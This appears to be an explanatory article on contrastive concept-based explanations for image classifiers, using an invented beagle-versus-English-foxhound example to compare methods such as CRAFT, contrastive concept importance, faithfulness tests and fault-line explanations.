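Other theories get their guarantees by restricting the concepts or the function that turns them into pictures. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) builds on evidence that trained networks represent many concepts linearly, which is also the idea behind concept vectors. According to Zheng and colleagues, work based on this assumption has shown that a method can recover the space of concepts up to a linear transformation. This guarantee doesn't by itself separate stripes (s) from hooves (h), because a method could satisfy it by recovering s + h and s − h.

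Some theories of how to separate the objects in a picture assume that each pixel depends on only one object, or that the objects' contributions simply add up. The first assumption fails when one animal partly hides another. These theories also leave out concepts like lighting, which affects many objects at once.

Zheng and colleagues don't claim that their condition replaces these assumptions. In their example, all the dog breeds bark and have fur, so comparing them can't isolate either concept. More pictures of the same breeds wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Adding cats, which have fur but don't bark, and a hairless dog breed would provide a suitable comparison for each concept.

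## Concepts that separate two similar classes (beagle and English foxhound)

Fur is good evidence that a picture shows a beagle and not a truck, but it hardly helps to tell a beagle from the similar-looking English foxhound. Scores that use only one class's logit, such as TCAV's, don't capture this difference. To explain why a network answered "beagle" and not "English foxhound", a researcher has to compare each concept's effects on the two logits.

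The table gives an invented example, in which a network detects four concepts in a picture of a beagle.

| Concept | Effect on beagle logit | Effect on foxhound logit | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | +4 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Three-coloured coat | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Dog lead | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Short muzzle | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

Floppy ears add the most to the beagle logit but matter least for the choice between the two breeds, multiplying the odds of "beagle" over "English foxhound" by only 1.6. A short muzzle adds the least to the beagle logit but matters most for the choice, multiplying these odds by 7.4. The coat also raises the beagle logit, but it favours the foxhound because it raises the foxhound logit more. A logit difference of 3 makes "beagle" e³, or about 20, times as probable as "English foxhound".

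*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) computes the last column of such a table for concepts that a program discovers in a trained network.

### Splitting activations into concepts

Their program finds the concepts by matrix factorisation, following Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*. CRAFT starts with pictures that the network assigns to a class, including wrongly assigned ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts crops from these pictures and records a layer's activations for each crop. If A is the table of activations, with a row for each crop, the program looks for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

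A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) for ears and (0, 1, 1) for fur. A crop with activations (4, 5, 3) contains 2 of the ears vector and 3 of the fur vector. ACE would have to put this crop in a single cluster. For a new picture, the program keeps the vectors fixed and searches for the amounts of each that best reproduce the picture's activations.

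Fel and colleagues note that the solution is generally not unique. For example, two crops with activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) could be different mixtures of the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or pure examples of the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both solutions are exact, and the formula doesn't favour the one a person would recognise. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer to find narrower concepts. Participants who saw a crop with the original concept and a narrower one thought the narrower one fitted better about 75% of the time.

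CRAFT measures a concept's importance for one class at a time. It scales all the concepts up and down at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the class's logit depends on each concept. This importance can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a concept favours the class over a particular alternative.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. Participants studied pictures with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over three sessions.

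| Pictures | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 78.6% | 86.1% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 47.0% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped people a great deal with the huskies and wolves, where the task was to discover a bias in the classifier. With the two foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, possibly because the concepts for the two foxes looked alike, but the study didn't test this. None of the six heatmap methods in the study beat the baseline on the foxes either, so the difficulty isn't specific to concepts.

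### Dividing the difference between two logits

Visser and colleagues factorise the last activations before a ResNet50's final layer, with ten concepts for each ImageNet class. They then divide the difference between two logits among the concepts with a technique called integrated gradients:

CCIᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂uᵢ dα.

M is the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit, uᵢ is the picture's score for concept i, and u′ᵢ is the starting score, 0 for every concept. The program raises all the scores together from their starting values to their actual values (α is the fraction of the way) and adds up how much each concept changes M along the way. A positive total means the concept favours the beagle, and a negative total means it favours the foxhound.

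In a ResNet50, usually only one linear layer follows these activations. Each step then has the same effect, and the formula reduces to the concept's score times its effect per unit on M. Suppose floppy ears have a score of 2, and each unit of that score adds 2 to the beagle logit and 1.75 to the foxhound logit. Their contribution is 2 × (2 − 1.75) = 0.5, as in the table. Since scores are never negative, a concept in such a network favours the same breed in every picture, though more strongly in some than in others.

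Showing the two logits separately distinguishes concepts that have similar contributions for different reasons. A contribution near zero can mean that the network ignores the concept or that the concept strongly raises both logits, as the floppy ears do. A large contribution can come from an effect on one logit, as with the lead, or from opposite effects on both, as with the short muzzle.

### Beagles, foxhounds and ridgebacks

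The network that Visser and colleagues tested confuses beagles with English foxhounds more often than it confuses most pairs of classes. Of the ten beagle concepts, which they number instead of naming, concept 9 was important for the beagle class but much less important for distinguishing beagles from foxhounds. Concept 2 mattered more for distinguishing the two breeds than for the beagle class, and it favoured the foxhound. A list of the most important beagle concepts would not show these differences.

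Several concepts had large effects on both the beagle and foxhound logits, and these effects partly cancelled out. The same ten concepts separated beagles more clearly from Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Several raised the beagle logit while hardly affecting the ridgeback logit or slightly lowering it. Concept 9 still raised both, but its effect on the beagle logit was more dominant than in the comparison with foxhounds. The network had fewer concepts to tell a beagle from a foxhound, which Visser and colleagues suggest may help explain why it confuses the two.

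### Removing concepts from the activations

If the contributions are right, removing a concept that favours one breed should move the network's output towards the other. Visser and colleagues tested this by setting concept scores to zero and rebuilding the activations from the remaining scores, and separately by removing each concept's direction from the original activations.

In a test on 202 pairs of classes, removing the top two concepts from the original activations moved the difference between the logits further in the predicted direction than removing two random concepts. The advantage over removing the two most important concepts for the class was clearest when the aim was to remove evidence for the other class. Ordinary importance has no sign, so it can't identify such evidence.

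The first kind of removal is a weak test if only a linear layer follows, because setting a concept's score to zero then changes the rebuilt difference by exactly that concept's contribution, so the prediction can't fail. Removing directions from the original activations is a more demanding test, but it can produce activations that the network itself never produces. In the three-unit example, a crop showing only fur has activations (0, 1, 1). Removing the ears direction, (2, 1, 0), changes them to (−0.4, 0.8, 1), even though the crop contains no ears. The first value is also negative, which never happens in this layer.

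Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise both problems about deletion tests in general: nobody knows how to delete one concept without affecting others, and a network can behave unpredictably on unrealistic activations. They propose instead to predict each logit by multiplying the concept scores by their importances and adding the results, then to measure the error over all classes. Including every class matters for similar pairs, because an explanation that reproduces the beagle logit perfectly but underestimates the foxhound logit by 2 makes the network appear to favor beagle more than it does.

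Kumar and Ahuja also checked the measures by replacing a perfect explanation with a random one. One version of ConceptSHAP's completeness measure trains a small network on the concept scores. It gave 9.0% accuracy for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the random one. With their own measure, they found that many visually convincing concept explanations are not faithful to the network.

### Evidence for dogs in general

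Concepts that favour the beagle over the foxhound may still be mostly evidence for a dog. To measure this, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for a pair and compared the effect on the pair with the effect on a broader category, such as dogs against all other ImageNet classes:

specificity = (change for the pair) / (change for the pair + change for the category).

They ignored the direction of the changes. The result is 0.5 if both changes are equally large and lower if the removal mainly affects the broader category. They repeated this for 12 classes from different parts of ImageNet, comparing each with increasingly distant classes and using increasingly broad categories.

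For beagles and foxhounds, specificity was low when the category was dogs or carnivores. Removing the concepts that best separate the two hounds therefore also changed how strongly the network predicted dogs in general. Across the 12 classes, specificity tended to rise as the second class became less similar to the first or the category became broader.

Specificity rises as the two classes become less similar, partly because it is calculated from the difference between their logit changes. Suppose removing floppy ears lowers the beagle logit by 4, the foxhound logit by 3.5 and the truck logit by 0, and changes the contrast between dogs and everything else by 3. The specificity is 0.5/(0.5 + 3), or 0.14, for beagle and foxhound, and 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57, for beagle and truck. The same concept looks four times as specific when beagles are compared with trucks, only because trucks don't share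 it. The low values for similar classes are more informative, because they show that even the best available concepts aren't specific to one breed.

### A concept list made from beagles

The experiments describe both breeds with concepts found in pictures that the network classified as beagles. A unit that responds only to a feature that foxhounds have and beagles lack is inactive in these pictures, so its value is 0 in every beagle concept, and no combination of those concepts can represent the feature. Concepts found in pictures classified as foxhounds could include the feature and explain the same choice differently. As with ACE, the method does not match one class's concepts to another's. It also works with the other class's concepts or a shared list, but Visser and colleagues leave shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders, for future work.

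Factorisation also loses information, which matters more for a difference between two logits than for a single logit. Suppose the true logits are 15.0 for beagle and 14.5 for foxhound. If the rebuilt activations make the beagle logit 3% too low and the foxhound logit 3% too high, they become about 14.6 and 14.9, so foxhound now scores higher. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of the contributions but found that factorisation largely preserves their order and direction. They tested only one ResNet50, so it is unclear how far this holds for other networks.

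### Finding concepts by comparing two classes

A researcher can also compare the two classes earlier, to find the concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, train a linear classifier to separate the activations that support one class from those that support the other. They keep only the activations on the first class's side, give more weight to those further from the boundary, and factorise the result into four concepts, each shown as a crop from a photograph.

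To check an explanation, they stack its four crops into one picture and see whether the network recognises the class. When they explained each class separately, it did so for 911 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even though they used only crops that the network assigned to other classes. For basketball, two crops were almost enough, one showing a numbered jersey and the other feet on a gym floor. The network labelled each as volleyball, but together they gave basketball a probability of 0.87. The network can therefore identify basketball from two concepts that volleyball shares, though a person could not.

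The check failed for Alaskan malamutes in another ResNet50, trained to resist small manipulations of its input. The crops for the malamute looked much like those for the Siberian husky, and the network gave the stacked picture a probability of 0.42 for husky and 0.26 for malamute. With the concepts from the comparison, the probability of malamute rose to 0.81. But three of the four concepts showed grass, and only one showed a dog's head.

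Herdt and Otero Baguer then pasted crops into 128 pictures that the network had classified as huskies.

| Pasted into the picture | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Tail | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| Dog's head | 0.444 | 0.325 |

The grass favoured the malamute, and the black patch shows that covering part of the picture doesn't explain this. The effect was modest, and husky remained more probable on average. The tail brought the two breeds' probabilities closest together. The head greatly raised both, as expected of evidence the breeds share.

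Like other linear separators, this one picks up any difference between the two sets of pictures. Comparing only two classes may leave those differences mixed together, as in the identifiability theorem.

Herdt and Otero Baguer also moved the activations of pictures across the boundary, which raised the average probability of the desired class from almost 0 to 0.995. But they chose the pairs of classes at random from 1,000, so most pairs were probably easy to tell apart.

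*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations* compares individual pictures instead of whole classes.

For a picture of a teapot, *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) finds the vase picture with the most similar activations. It treats each of 512 neurons as a concept and ranks the concepts in each picture by their contribution to the prediction. It then drops every concept that occurs in both pictures and lists the rest as reasons for "teapot" rather than "vase".

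Dropping shared concepts shortens the list but can remove part of the answer. In the hound example, the coat would be dropped because both breeds have it, even though it shifts the choice towards the foxhound by 1. The lists are still long, with a median of about 17 concepts in the group of strongest contributors and about 100 in the weakest. Each group accounts for a quarter of the total contribution, so a group of weaker concepts has to contain more of them. The paper nevertheless presents the difference as evidence that relevant concepts give simpler explanations.

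### The smallest change that alters the answer

Another kind of explanation gives the smallest set of concepts whose removal or addition would change the network's answer. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) calls this set a fault-line and computes it for a chosen alternative class. For example, changing the answer from goat to sheep might take adding wool and removing the beard and horns. In the hound example, removing the short muzzle and the lead lowers the difference from 3 to −0.5, so the answer becomes foxhound. Removing any other pair doesn't change the answer. The floppy ears aren't in the set, even though they have the largest effect on the beagle logit.

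*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in detail and tests it on people. The program finds influential image regions, clusters them into concepts, and uses TCAV to identify which concepts matter for each class. It then changes the activations rather than the picture, with a penalty for each concept so that it uses only a few.

In the study, participants saw 25 pictures with explanations of a network's answers and then predicted its answers for eight new pictures. People without a background in computer vision scored 69.1% with fault-lines, 49.7% with TCAV and 21.4% without explanations. Experts scored 70.5%, 55.1% and 28.1%, respectively. The groups were small (12 non-experts or five experts each), and the researchers had removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand. The overall scores don't show how much fault-lines help with pairs as similar as the two hounds.

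In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that explain a prediction. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever of the other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. Checking every combination of the other concepts would take too long, so the program only checks the prediction with all of them removed. This shortcut is valid if restoring a concept never changes the prediction from the original one to another.

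The hound example violates that assumption. Suppose beagle and foxhound are the only classes, and their logits are equal when no concept is present. With floppy ears alone, the beagle logit is 0.5 higher and the network predicts "beagle", so the shortcut counts floppy ears as sufficient. Restoring the coat makes the beagle logit 0.5 lower than the foxhound logit, and the prediction changes to "English foxhound". Any concept that favours the other class can cause this error, as concept 2 might in the beagle experiment. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for the assumption from tests on ten ImageNet categories of animals and objects, such as cats and trucks, and ten kinds of satellite picture, but most of these classes differ from each other more than the two hounds do.

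They took concept names from a general vocabulary and used CLIP to find the matching directions. For most of the behaviours they studied, such as correctly recognising cars, ten or fewer explanations covered all the pictures. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more pictures than longer ones. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships. This works when no other class is usually photographed in harbours, but it wouldn't separate two kinds of ship. Some common explanations made little sense, such as "fairy" for fields of annual crops.

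Their contrastive explanations also require the answer to change, but not to a particular class. Removing such a set from a picture of a beagle might change the answer to "basset hound", which would not show what separates the beagle from the foxhound.
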